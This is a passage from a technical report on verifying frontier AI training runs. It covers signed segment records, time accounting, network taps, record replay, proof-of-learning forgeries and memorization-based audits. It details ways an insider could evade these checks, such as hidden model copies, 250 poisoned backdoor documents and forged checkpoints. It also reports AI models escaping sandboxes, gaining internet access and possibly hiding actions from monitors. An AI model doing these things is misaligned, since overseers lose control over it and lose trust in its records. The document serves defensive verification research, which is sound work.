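None of the seven checks can detect a copy that the insider trains and keeps. Checkpoint 23,000 stays in storage and the job resumes from it, so the records accurately describe how the released model was trained. But the developer also has a second model, trained from the same checkpoint on the pirated books. This doesn't affect customers of the released model, but a regulator who wants to know about every powerful model, or the total compute used, would have incomplete information.

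If the copy trains on machines with the same attester, that attester signs records for it under a different run identifier. A verifier who searches the log only by the example run's identifier will miss them. A search for every record whose input is checkpoint 23,000 will find both continuations, unless the insider altered the copy before training it. Changing even one number in the copy would give it a new digest, so the verifier should also ask where every other starting checkpoint in the log came from.

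If the copy is moved to machines without an attester, there is no record to find, so the verifier has to look at the hardware instead. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors confirm the entries, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work, and then check whether enough unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. This requires knowing where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart propose physical inspections, chip counts and security cameras to locate them, and consider most of the more technical methods years away from use.

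### What time accounting can rule out

A verifier can apply the same idea to a single run. If $T$ is the total time from start to finish, $N$ the number of steps the machines are known to have computed, and $t$ the time per step, then the same machines can have computed at most

$$\frac{T - N t}{t}$$

further steps. Suppose the example run finishes after 250 hours. Its 41,300 steps, including the 1,300 that it repeated after crashes, take 229.4 hours at 20 seconds each. The remaining 20.6 hours have room for about 3,700 hidden steps, or 9% of the planned run. If the verifier can confirm that loading checkpoints took 31 minutes at each of the three restarts, the limit falls to about 3,400.

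Faster machines can run more steps in the same break. The table gives the limits for single breaks at 180 steps an hour (20 seconds per step) and at 500 steps an hour. The first four durations come from figures in earlier sections or the example run, and the last is the length of a real training pause in 2026.

| Unexplained time | Steps at 180 an hour | Steps at 500 an hour | Share of 40,000 steps |
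|---|---|---|---|
| 31 minutes | 93 | 258 | 0.2% to 0.6% |
| 3.3 hours | 594 | 1,650 | 1.5% to 4.1% |
| 6 hours | 1,080 | 3,000 | 2.7% to 7.5% |
| 53 hours | 9,540 | 26,500 | 24% to 66% |
| 11 days | 47,520 | 132,000 | 119% to 330% |

Time accounting can therefore show that a six-hour break was too short for another full training run, but it cannot rule out a backdoor. At 1,000 documents per step, 250 poisoned documents fill a quarter of a step, which takes 1.8 seconds at 500 steps an hour and 5 seconds at the slower speed. These times are minimums, because the experiments with densely packed batches suggest that the attacker has to spread the documents over many steps. At one poisoned document per step, 250 ordinary steps would take between 30 and 83 minutes. The hidden job could finish sooner by using much smaller batches, so even an ordinary restart probably leaves enough time to insert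 a backdoor.

The limit also holds only if the verifier has times from a clock that the insider cannot change, such as the times at which an outside log received the records, and knows how fast the job can really run. If the insider claims 22 seconds per step for a job that needs only 20, the difference adds up to more than 22 hours over 40,000 steps, enough for 4,000 hidden steps without any suspicious break.

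Hidden training on other machines does not have to fit into the break. An insider who expects to need a replacement can start from checkpoint 10,000 on a second cluster, train it for days alongside the official run, and have it ready for the next crash. The state link would still catch the switch, but the length of the break would not indicate how much hidden training went into the replacement.

### Network taps between the servers

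Someone outside the developer's control can also watch the cluster directly. When many servers train a model together, they constantly exchange gradients and other intermediate results, which produces a lot of network traffic. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose using this traffic as evidence, together with a detailed description of the training that the developer commits to in advance.

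Before training starts, the developer publishes

$$h_{\text{commit}} = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, R(w_0)\big)$$

where the specification describes one complete training step, including the model's layers, the rounding rules and the way each batch comes from the dataset. $R$ is a Merkle root, a digest of many pieces of data that lets the developer later prove what one piece contained without revealing the rest. $w_0$ stands for the initial weights. The specification itself stays private.

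During training, the developer also publishes digests of selected intermediate results from every layer. An auditor's tap on the cables between the servers independently hashes the traffic. The auditor can then pick a step and ask for proof that the declared data, weights and procedure lead to both the published digests and the observed traffic. The developer reruns the step and produces a zero-knowledge proof. The rerun must give the same bits as the original, so the whole job must be deterministic.

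The simplest check needs no proof. Each step causes a predictable number of exchanges between servers, so the auditor can count the steps from network traffic and compare the total with the number declared. If the insider ran 500 hidden steps on the cluster during a break, the count would be 500 too high. The tap also counts the 1,300 steps that the example run lost in crashes, so the developer must declare those too, or an honest run will fail the check.

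Random checks on the data catch large violations quickly. If a developer trains on twice as much data as declared, seven checks find undeclared data with 99% probability, and 49 checks are enough if the developer uses 10% extra. Finding a small number of poisoned documents takes far more checks. If 250 of the example run's 40 million documents are poisoned and each check looks at one document, the auditor needs about 737,000 checks to find one with 99% probability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues similarly note that if the auditor checks 1,000 of 40,000 training steps, a single bad step has about a 2.5% chance of being checked.

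The taps also can't record what happens inside a server, and one server can do a lot of training. To measure the overhead of determinism, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs in a single machine. With 2,048-token sequences, each step took about half a second. An insider could take a checkpoint of that size and train it for 300 steps in under three minutes, without sending any gradients over the tapped cables. Larger models would need more servers, which would make the training harder to hide.

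Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their protocol would add about $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million training run. Most of that comes from making training deterministic, which slowed their test by 1.6% to 8.2%, depending on sequence length. This slowdown is the main part of the estimate that they measured, and they tested it on eight GPUs, a small sample for a cluster of thousands. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced the kind of proof they need for the backward pass of a complete language model, the step that computes the gradients. They say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The proposal also does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each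 token.

### Fingerprinting the traffic at the boundary

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place their taps where the data centre connects to the outside world. A gateway device hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later choose a hash and require the operator to present the matching data in a secure facility. Rerunning the declared work there shows whether it produced that data.

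The gateway also has to stop the operator from hiding messages in packet headers or timing, so it overwrites header fields that the sender can set freely and sends packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute numbers to the procedure that generates the random header values, so neither controls the result. Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment, so the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

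Taps at the data centre's boundary would help against the attack on checkpoint 23,000 if the insider trains the copy elsewhere. The checkpoint must then leave the data centre and come back, and the operator may have to explain both transfers. If the insider trains it inside, neither the training nor the return to storage passes through the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues say that such taps hinder the export of results but do not directly prevent hidden work.

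| Hidden activity | Taps between servers | Taps at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Training a copy on many servers | extra exchanges that match no declared step | no sign until something leaves |
| Training a copy inside one server | no sign | no sign until something leaves |
| Moving a checkpoint out and back | outside the protocol's checks | two transfers that the operator must explain |
| Training on twice the declared data | mismatch after a few random checks | a large transfer, unless the data were already inside |
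| Adding 250 poisoned documents | probably no sign | roughly 2 MB of text, easy to hide in other input |

Some information can still leak out. A language model's answers can vary slightly when someone repeats the same computation, and an operator can use this variation to encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of 40 megabits per second from a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days. Fully deterministic computation could remove most of this leak. Cankaya and colleagues do not limit hidden messages going in, which matters for poisoned data, because users can send a model almost any text.

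Their calculations assume a cluster that serves a chatbot. A training cluster sends out less text, but it may send checkpoints to remote storage. A verifier could compare those transfers with the digests in the segment records and ask about any checkpoint whose digest is missing.

The device exists only as a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. Storing a year of outgoing data from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost the operator up to about €22.5 million. They consider this figure very pessimistic because it assumes a separate packet for every token. The plan also relies on physical monitoring to ensure that the building has no other outgoing connection, a problem they leave to others.

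### OpenAI's pauses as long breaks

OpenAI paused its most advanced training more than once in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused such training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, another model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. Training restarted on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement that the pause began 11 days earlier, which would be 20 September.

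Suppose an attester had signed the last checkpoint before the September pause and the first one the job loaded afterwards. Matching digests would show that nobody had trained the checkpoint further during the pause and resumed the run from the result. But OpenAI could still have trained a copy for 11 days and kept it as a separate model, without changing either digest. At 20 seconds per step, 11 days is enough time for the entire example run.

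To rule out such a copy, a verifier would need an account of what all the company's chips did in those 11 days. Low electricity use would be good evidence if the chips had been idle, but OpenAI used the pause to let teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which also requires chips. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell workloads apart by power consumption when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector.

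An honest restart would also have changed some of the records. OpenAI patched software and tightened network restrictions, so the code and configuration digests might differ before and after the pause.

The security tests also show why a verifier should not rely only on a company's internal logs. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents found ways to escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet, although OpenAI found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden their activity from its monitors. The Straits Times reports that during an earlier review, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Neither newspaper describes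 an altered checkpoint. If an agent did alter one, comparing digests could reveal the change even when the logs did not, as long as the agent could not reach the attester's key or the last record before the pause.

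## Presenting old segment records again

An attacker can also misuse the records without tampering with any checkpoint. The attester's signature on a segment record stays valid after the run ends, so a developer can put the record in the wrong place in a chain or hand it over again months later. In a replay, the developer presents a genuine old record as evidence of something new. A developer can also mislead a verifier by leaving genuine records out.

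### Four misuses of genuine records

Suppose the developer of the example run must account for all the work its cluster did, and wants to hide a second model that took 9,000 steps to train. Record 4 also covers 9,000 steps, so presenting it twice would fill the gap exactly. This works only if the verifier adds up the records without checking the links between them. The state link breaks because the second copy starts from checkpoint 31,000, while the record before it ends at checkpoint 40,000. The record link also breaks because the second copy contains the digest of record 3 instead of record 4.

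Moving a record from one run into another usually fails as well. The developer might replace record 3 with the third record of an unrelated run that included safety training in that segment, but that record's digests and run identifier belong to the other run. If the other run started from checkpoint 23,000, its first record can follow record 2 without breaking the state link, but the run identifier still shows that the record came from a different run.

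Suppose a customer orders a new model, and the developer delivers last year's model with last year's four records. Every link between the records is still valid, and record 4 is still the latest record of that run. The run identifier helps only if the customer knows which identifier to expect. If the developer declares the identifier, they can declare the old one again.

The developer can also drop record 4 and release checkpoint 31,000, a truncation that only the chain-head check detects.

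| Misuse | State link | Record link | Run identifier | Chain head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 4 appears twice | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| A record from an unrelated run replaces record 3 | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| A record from a run that started at checkpoint 23,000 follows record 2 | passes | fails, unless that record names record 2 as its predecessor | fails | fails |
| An old chain answers a new request | passes | passes | passes, unless the verifier expects a new identifier | passes |
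| Record 4 is missing | passes | passes | passes | fails |

Truncation is an old problem in computer logging. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) notes that changing the signing key after every entry protects earlier entries from alteration but does not stop an attacker from removing the last ones. One remedy, which *EmLog* (2017) credits to Ma and colleagues, is a single combined signature for the whole log that the signer updates with each entry. This helps only if the attacker has no copy of an earlier combined signature. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) warns that attackers can also truncate a log if the system outputs unencrypted authentication tags along with the entries. A developer who receives a signed record at every checkpoint of the example run similarly has 40 valid places to end the chain.

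Someone else therefore has to hold the chain head. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), a smart device sends one hash per log entry to a trusted party. For the example run, this would be 40 hashes of 32 bytes each. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on AI agent logs, proves that a retained summary containing the log's digest and length can be used to detect any shorter log. The summary does not protect entries added later. If a regulator last received a summary at step 31,000, the developer can still hide the final 9,000 steps.

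An attacker may also crash the machine so that missing entries look like accidental damage. According to the 2019 logging paper, Blass and Noubir showed that all secure logging systems of their time were vulnerable to this. In training, the signing order described earlier limits the damage, because each record reaches another machine first.

### Why replay cannot falsify ancestry

No misuse of old records that passes the state link results in a false account of how the model was produced. To see why, let record $i$ describe a computation $f_i$ that turned state $x_i$ into state $y_i$ using data $d_i$. The computation includes any rounding differences that occurred, and the record contains the digests $H(x_i)$ and $H(y_i)$ of the full states.

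Since the attester is honest, each of these computations took place at some time. The state link requires

$$H(y_i) = H(x_{i+1})$$

and nobody can find two different states with the same digest, so $y_i = x_{i+1}$. Putting the four records together gives

$$y_4 = f_4(f_3(f_2(f_1(x_1,d_1),d_2),d_3),d_4)$$

The chain is a true derivation of the final model from the initial state, regardless of when the segments ran, on which machines, or under which run identifiers. If a record from a second run fits after record 2, the second run's model does descend from checkpoint 23,000. Last year's chain correctly describes last year's model, and the truncated chain does the same for checkpoint 31,000.

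A duplicate breaks the state link for the same reason. A segment can follow itself only if it ends in the state where it began, which is impossible in ordinary training because the step number is part of the state. The record of a resharding can follow itself if the attester hashes the contents rather than the files, but repeating it adds no training steps.

The records can fit together even if the segments ran out of order. If training is deterministic and the developer repeats segment 2 in November, the result is exactly the same checkpoint 23,000 as in August. The November record then fits between the August records of segments 1 and 3. The dates don't fit a single run, but the computation is the same.

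The argument shows one way to arrive at the weights but doesn't rule out others. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger goal, proving that a training transcript is the only feasible one that leads to the observed weights. The difference matters if the code can do something other than ordinary training. For example, a program could ignore checkpoint 23,000 and load a finished model that the developer had trained on pirated books. The attester would sign a true record, and the state link would hold. The verifier must therefore check the code digest against the list of approved versions, as before.

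### What replay can falsify

A developer can still use a true derivation to support false claims. For example, they can present last year's chain as evidence of training done this year, or sell the same model and chain to two customers who each paid for a separate training run.

An old record may not show which policy was in force when the segment ran. Suppose the developer withdraws a version of the training code on 1 October because of a security flaw. A segment that used this version is acceptable if it ran in September but not if it ran in November, and an undated record does not show when it ran.

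To check a claim about total compute, or a claim that the developer trained nothing else, the verifier needs more than one chain. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), trusted software records the amount of computation, for instance in GPU-hours, on each certificate it issues. If the verifier independently knows how much the chips computed in total, the developer can account for all of it only by disclosing every certificate. An obvious way to cheat is to submit duplicates in place of the certificates that the developer wants to hide.

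*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special processors that attach a compute receipt to each intermediate result. The verifier can trace the receipts back to the random initial weights and add up the receipts, but the processors must track the origin of each result closely enough to avoid double-counting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also includes protection against double-counting when it describes this design, and says the design could support claims that certain operations did not take place.

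Even an honest developer can cause double-counting. If the second model started from checkpoint 23,000 and trained for another 9,000 steps, its history contains 32,000 steps. Adding this to the first model's 40,000 gives 72,000, but the two models took only 49,000 steps because they share records 1 and 2. To get the cluster's total, the verifier should count each record digest once, then add the 1,300 steps lost in crashes.

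### When the ancestry argument fails

The argument assumes that equal digests mean equal states. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking training by repeating parts of it, defines the state as the trainable weights and any optimizer state needed to resume. If the digest covers only the weights, an insider can start a separate job from the weights of checkpoint 23,000 with the forged running averages described earlier. The attester signs a record of that job that appears to follow record 2, although training from the real checkpoint would not have produced the same result.

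Weights-only digests also let duplicate records pass the state link. A segment with a learning rate of zero leaves the weights unchanged, so its input and output digests are the same. The developer could insert its record ten times, and only the record link and index would reveal the duplicates.

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, saves the weights, optimizer state and data-augmentation state at the start of each segment, but only the weights at the end. A verifier can therefore compare only the weights between the end of one segment and the start of the next. Saving a digest of the full final state would extend this check to the optimizer and data-augmentation state.

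Approximate fingerprints, such as Liu and Sharma's sketch of the weights, weaken the argument in another way, because different weights can have the same sketch. An insider who found a suitable change could alter checkpoint 23,000 without affecting its sketch, train from the altered copy and insert the resulting record after record 2.

Liu and Sharma also compute a full hash of each released checkpoint that includes the run's nonce and the preceding record, so two runs that release identical weights get different hashes. This prevents a developer from moving the checkpoint record to another run, but the verifier also cannot compare these hashes across runs to establish ancestry. A segment record should therefore have both an ordinary digest of the state and a separate run identifier.

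The argument fails if the hardware quote does not identify a checkpoint. A quote is a signed statement from a trusted execution environment about the software it started with. If the quote shows only that approved training software started on a genuine processor, the verifier has no input or output digests to compare, so the developer could present one quote from August as evidence for all four segments.

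### Linking an output to its most recent execution

Adding hashes of the input and output to the quote solves that problem only if the software behaves correctly after it starts. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, consider an attacker who exploits a bug in the running program. The attacker might replace a model's weights after the software has hashed them, or have a different model write the answer.

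Their system, EVOLVE, is meant to prove that a requested operation ran and that only its most recent execution wrote the output. It runs inside a virtual machine that the processor protects from the host computer:

1. Before deployment, a compiler tool changes the program so that most memory writes and all indirect calls (calls to an address the program determines while running) go through a small monitor. Writes to ordinary local variables are exempt.
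2. The verifier sends an input, the name of the operation and a fresh random challenge.
3. The monitor stores the input, authorises only the requested operation to write the output, and starts it.
4. During execution, the monitor checks each write and indirect call that reaches it. A violation sets one of its flags to zero.
5. When the operation finishes, the monitor puts the input, output, flags and challenge into a report for the hardware to sign.
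6. The verifier checks the signature, the software measurement and the challenge, then confirms that all four flags are one. They show that the operation started and finished without any forbidden writes or calls.

If another model wrote the output, the flag for memory writes is zero. An old report fails because it contains the wrong challenge. The challenge check needs care in any implementation, because the formally verified routine that fills the report covers only the input, output and flags, while the challenge appears in the protocol in the appendix.

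Chantasantitam and colleagues tested EVOLVE on small classifiers, none larger than about 29 MB. Processing a request took on average 1.07 times as long as normal for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks, with a worst case of 3.73 times. Each monitored write took about half a microsecond, so models that wrote often and computed little slowed down most. The added delay was at most 1.9 milliseconds per request. Total running time was roughly three seconds, most of it spent starting the virtual machine, and stayed within 0.4% of normal in nearly every test.

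These figures are of little use for estimating the overhead on large training runs. EVOLVE currently supports only inference (running a finished model) on ordinary processors, and its monitor cannot detect writes on a GPU. At half a microsecond per write, sending one write for each of 7 billion weights through the monitor would take about 58 minutes per training step. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest combining EVOLVE with systems such as Atlas and using it for training operations, but they have not tested this.

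For a training segment, such evidence could show that the requested job produced the output checkpoint, but not that the job started from the right checkpoint. Even the most recent execution can use an old input, so the verifier also needs the state link and the chain head.

### Nonces and run identifiers

To check that training is recent, the verifier can send a nonce before training starts. The attester puts the nonce in record 1 and signs the record. Because the records are linked, the whole chain depends on the nonce, and an old chain cannot contain it. If record 1 has room for only one nonce, the developer also cannot present the same chain to two customers who each supplied their own nonce.

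When a nonce arrives after training, the attester can sign it together with the digest of record 4. The signature shows that record 4 was the latest record in the chain when the request arrived, as long as nobody has reset the attester to an old state, which a counter can prevent. The signature does not show when the training took place.

The verifier also has to remember which nonces they have used. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the answers of language-model services, notes that nonces help detect replays when combined with time limits, issue times or a verifier's own replay rules.

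A customer who arrives after training cannot have supplied a nonce at the start. Instead, the attester could put an unpredictable public value into record 1, such as the hash of the latest block in a public blockchain. *SciCheck* uses this kind of value to choose which segments to check.

The run identifier and index protect only against moved, missing or repeated records, so a developer could still present an old chain of records again. But if the verifier's nonce also serves as the run identifier, the developer cannot declare an old identifier for a new run.

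### Timestamps and public logs

A nonce shows the earliest time the attester can have signed a record, and a timestamp from an outside authority shows the latest. The developer sends the record's digest to the authority, which adds the time and signs both. If the verifier sends a nonce at 9:00 on 1 August and the authority timestamps record 4 at 19:00 on 11 August, all four segments must have run within those 250 hours. With the timestamp alone, the verifier could not rule out that they ran months earlier.

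An authority can also prove the order of documents by putting them in a hash chain. But as *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* points out, checking an early entry in a long chain means computing every hash from there to the end. Checking an entry in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, takes far fewer hashes.

Suppose a public log first contains records 1 and 2, with hashes $r_1$ and $r_2$, and later adds records 3 and 4. Its roots before and after are

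$$R_2 = H(r_1 \,\|\, r_2), \qquad R_4 = H\big(R_2 \,\|\, H(r_3 \,\|\, r_4)\big)$$

In a consistency proof, a verifier who saved $R_2$ requests $H(r_3 \,\|\, r_4)$ from the log, combines the two and compares the result with $R_4$. If they match, the new log still contains the old records unchanged. In an inclusion proof, the operator shows that record 3 is in the log by supplying $r_4$ and $R_2$, from which the verifier can again compute $R_4$. With a million entries, this takes only about 20 hashes.

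Neither proof shows that the developer has presented every record of a run, so the verifier must still search the log, as with Atlas, or rely on someone who monitors all new entries. The operator could also show different logs to different verifiers, so the verifiers should compare the roots they receive. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) notes that timestamps and public logs such as Certificate Transparency, which records website certificates, depend on a designated authority or log system.

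Public logs also cannot show records that nobody submitted. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) describes a system that records how a training pipeline uses each example and commits the Merkle root of these records to a blockchain. Logging added less than 2% to the training time of a small image classifier, but two graph-based models took about 2.5 and 2.9 times as long to train. The recomputed roots always matched the committed ones, which shows that nobody changed the records after the commitment. Chen and colleagues state that the system does not protect against an operator who suppresses records before committing the root.

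How often the developer commits the records therefore matters. Chen and colleagues describe periodic commitments, but their written procedure makes one only after all training epochs finish, so an operator would have the whole run to edit the records. *SciCheck* commits a root after every epoch. Even that may be too rare for a large language model trained in only one pass through its data. In the example run, the attester should submit a record at every checkpoint.

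### Replaying a run-level statement

A run-level statement avoids some of these problems because it covers the whole run in one record instead of joining separate segment records. The developer cannot insert a segment twice, replace one with a segment from another run, or drop the last one. A continuous observer that signs only at step 40,000 also produces no earlier signature for checkpoint 31,000.

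But the developer can replay the whole statement. If a customer orders a new model and receives last year's model with last year's statement, the signature and both ends are still correct. Tan and colleagues bind their proposed statement to the model's digest, so nobody can transfer its claims to a different model. This does not stop a developer from giving the same model and statement to another customer. Their statement also includes start and end times, which would expose the replay if the customer can trust them.

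A nonce can show that a run-level statement is fresh only if the signer receives it before training starts. A continuous observer can record the nonce at step zero and include it in the final statement. A release engineer who signs after training can add a new nonce to a statement about last year's files, so the nonce would prove only that the signature is new.

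## Auditing a run when the record-keeper may be dishonest

A developer who controls the attester's signing key can forge a run's records without tampering with any checkpoint. Suppose they trained a model on pirated books and want records of 40,000 steps on the declared data. They can make up a series of states leading from random initial weights to the finished model, hash each one, and sign a record for each stretch between consecutive states. The state links hold because the developer computes the digests on both sides of each link from the same file. The signatures, indices and record links are also correct. Such a chain proves only that the records are consistent with each other.

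The digests still work as commitments. Once the developer has sent them to someone outside the company, it can't replace the corresponding files without detection. An auditor can then ask for two neighbouring checkpoints and check whether the declared training leads from one to the other. The example run has 41 checkpoints, including the initial one, which divide its 40,000 steps into 40 intervals of 1,000. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the checkpoints take up about 3.9 TB, so the developer can easily keep them all until the audit.

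### Re-execution and its tolerance

To re-execute an interval, the auditor loads its starting checkpoint, trains it on the declared batches with the declared code and settings, and compares the result with the interval's final checkpoint. One interval of the example run takes 5.6 hours on a cluster as fast as the developer's. Repeating all 40 would take more than nine days, so an auditor will usually repeat only a few.

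Honest training often fails the simplest test, which is whether the two results are identical. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the representable numbers in that range are 8 apart, while subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in an order that depends on the chip and on how the software divides the work, and the resulting small rounding differences can grow as training continues.

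The auditor therefore needs a tolerance. Choi and colleagues measure the error relative to how far the weights moved during the interval:

$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\left(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

Here $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the reported weights at the two ends of the interval, and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's result. If both runs moved the weights by a distance of 10 and ended 0.2 apart, the error is 0.02. If the developer skipped the training and reported the same weights at both ends, the error is 2, the largest possible value.

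A low tolerance leads to false accusations, and a high one leaves room for cheating. The auditor can estimate the noise by rerunning a training interval several times. Deterministic training would allow a tolerance of zero, and the auditor could just compare digests, but would need hardware and software that reproduce every rounding step.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Re-execution became an auditing method as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the owner keeps a log of checkpoints and training data, and a verifier re-executes parts of the training. A thief who has only the final weights would not have this log. But by 2022, other researchers had shown how to forge one with less computation than honest training takes.

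Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, describe four forgeries:

- Tiny steps. The forger picks random points between fresh initial weights and the stolen model, each step smaller than the verifier's allowance for hardware noise, and declares a learning rate close to zero. The verifier's rerun hardly moves, so it lands within the allowance.
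- A hidden pull. The forger trains with the loss $L + \alpha\, d(M_i, M)$, where $d(M_i, M)$ is the distance from the current model to the stolen one. A large $\alpha$ gets there in far fewer passes through the data than honest training.
- A straight line. The forger mixes the initial weights and the stolen model in gradually changing proportions.
- Backward training. The forger starts from the stolen model, trains it towards the initial weights on wrongly labelled data, and reverses the order of the checkpoints.

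The relative error above would expose the tiny steps. The rerun stays at its starting weights while the reported weights move, so the error is close to 2 however short the step is. The hidden pull works if the verifier accepts any program as the training code. In the example run, the code digest must be on a list of approved versions, so the developer would have to declare the ordinary code, and a rerun without the pull would end at different weights from the reported ones.

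The straight line and backward training come with no matching training data, so they suit cases where privacy rules keep the data from the verifier. Chang and colleagues used backward training to defeat a published test that judges a record by six statistics of its checkpoints. When they saved a checkpoint only every five passes through the data, the forged and honest records matched on five of the six statistics. On the sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, the forgery looked better than the honest record, at 0.019 against 0.021.

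They then looked for a difference from honest training that no low-computation forgery can avoid. They assume that, without using the stolen model, nobody can reach it from honest initial weights with less computation than its owner used. They also assume that finding data that produce a chosen update takes more computation than computing an update. Under these assumptions, they prove that an honest sequence of checkpoints has more mutual information with its training data than a sequence from a manipulated training program. Mutual information measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. It is lower for the forged sequence because the forger directs that sequence toward the stolen model, which leaves the data with less influence.

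Nobody can measure mutual information directly for sequences this large. Chang and colleagues instead have the verifier construct a small set of artificial images that would move a model along the reported checkpoints. The verifier trains new models on these images and tests them on real ones. If the new models do badly, the checkpoints probably contain few traces of real data. In tests with two image datasets and three types of network, the honest record scored higher than all seven forgeries when the artificial set was at its largest (500 or 1,000 images), with a margin of 7% to 41% over the best forgery. With 10 or 100 images, a forgery usually scored highest.

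This guarantee does not extend to a dishonest developer. The method picks the best of several competing records, while a regulator has only the developer's. The proof also assumes that a forger wants to spend less than the honest trainer. A developer who trained on pirated books has already paid for real training and may be willing to pay more to conceal the books. Choi and colleagues therefore pursue the harder goal of a protocol that resists any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. They don't claim to have reached it, and they describe their tests as heuristics.

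### Testing what the model remembers

The main experiments by Choi and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. They trained it for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens of web text, just under one pass through the dataset. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which gave them 18 intervals to attack.

Their cheapest test relies on short-term memory. For a training example $d$ and weights $W$, they define

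$$\mathcal M(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d$$

On average, this value was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example, then gradually declined. An auditor can therefore check whether each checkpoint shows the strongest memorization of the data from its own interval. This requires running the model but not training it. The full set of tests calculates four losses for every hundredth example, and each loss takes about a third of the compute of a training update, so the tests add $4 \times 0.01 / 3 \approx 1.3\%$ to the compute of the original run. The developer must also derive the initial weights and data order from the dataset, as described earlier.

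In the first attack, the researchers joined two runs after the ninth checkpoint. The jump in the weights mentioned earlier revealed the switch, and so did the memory test, because the later checkpoints had no lasting memory of the data from before the switch.

An attacker can avoid the jump by inserting artificial checkpoints on a straight line between the two models. Choi and colleagues did this from the fifth checkpoint onwards, choosing the points so that their loss on unseen text exactly matched the honest run's. The memory test still detected them using 1% of the data, because none of the artificial checkpoints showed memorization of the data from its own interval. An attacker could fix this by briefly training each one on the declared data, but that would move the weights further, which the auditor might notice.

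To detect skipped data, the auditor measures how much each example's loss changed relative to unseen text during the interval, and finds the value below which the bottom tenth of the unseen examples lie. Suppose only 1% of the declared training examples fall below it when the model has trained on all of them. If the developer skips half of the examples, the share rises to

$$0.5 \times 1\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 5.5\%$$

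Dividing by the 10% for unseen text gives 0.55, an upper limit on the share of data that was skipped. In GPT-2, this estimate distinguished honest intervals from those where the researchers had removed 5%, 50% or 95% of the data. It was too loose to be useful in a smaller, 70-million-parameter model. A high value does not prove that anything is missing, so the auditor has to re-execute the interval to confirm that data was skipped.

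Added data are harder to find, because the auditor cannot test the model's memory of text they don't have. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to the first, tenth or last interval. The memory test did not detect the additions. But the weights moved unusually far in the attacked interval, and re-executing it produced weights that differed from the reported checkpoint by more than the hardware noise. In the 70-million-parameter model, re-execution also detected an addition of about 3% (1/32).

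| Attack on GPT-2 | What exposed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs joined together | jump in the weights; no memory of earlier data | |
| Artificial checkpoints on a straight line | no memory of the interval's own data | loss on unseen text |
| Skipped data | estimate of the skipped share | |
| Added data | large movement of the weights, then re-execution | memory test |

A developer who adds undeclared data could hide the larger change in the weights by skipping an equal amount of declared data, or by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while. Adding data to every interval would also keep any single interval from standing out. Choi and colleagues therefore want the auditor to re-execute some random intervals as well as the suspicious ones.

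They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few intervals would escape detection, and that their method cannot yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. If a developer puts all 250 poisoned documents from the earlier example into one interval of the example run, they make up 0.025% of its million documents, far less than the 3% addition. Even if the auditor re-executes that interval, the difference may be within the tolerance. With deterministic training, a single changed document would almost certainly change the digest.

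Liu and Sharma later ran these statistical tests against the same data attacks they had used to test their own attester. Unlike the attester, the tests did not reliably detect added data. This agrees with what Choi and colleagues had found, but Liu and Sharma did not compare the attester with Choi and colleagues' full protocol, which adds re-execution. Liu and Sharma's attester does not protect against a developer who has extracted its keys.

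### Statistics that a developer can copy

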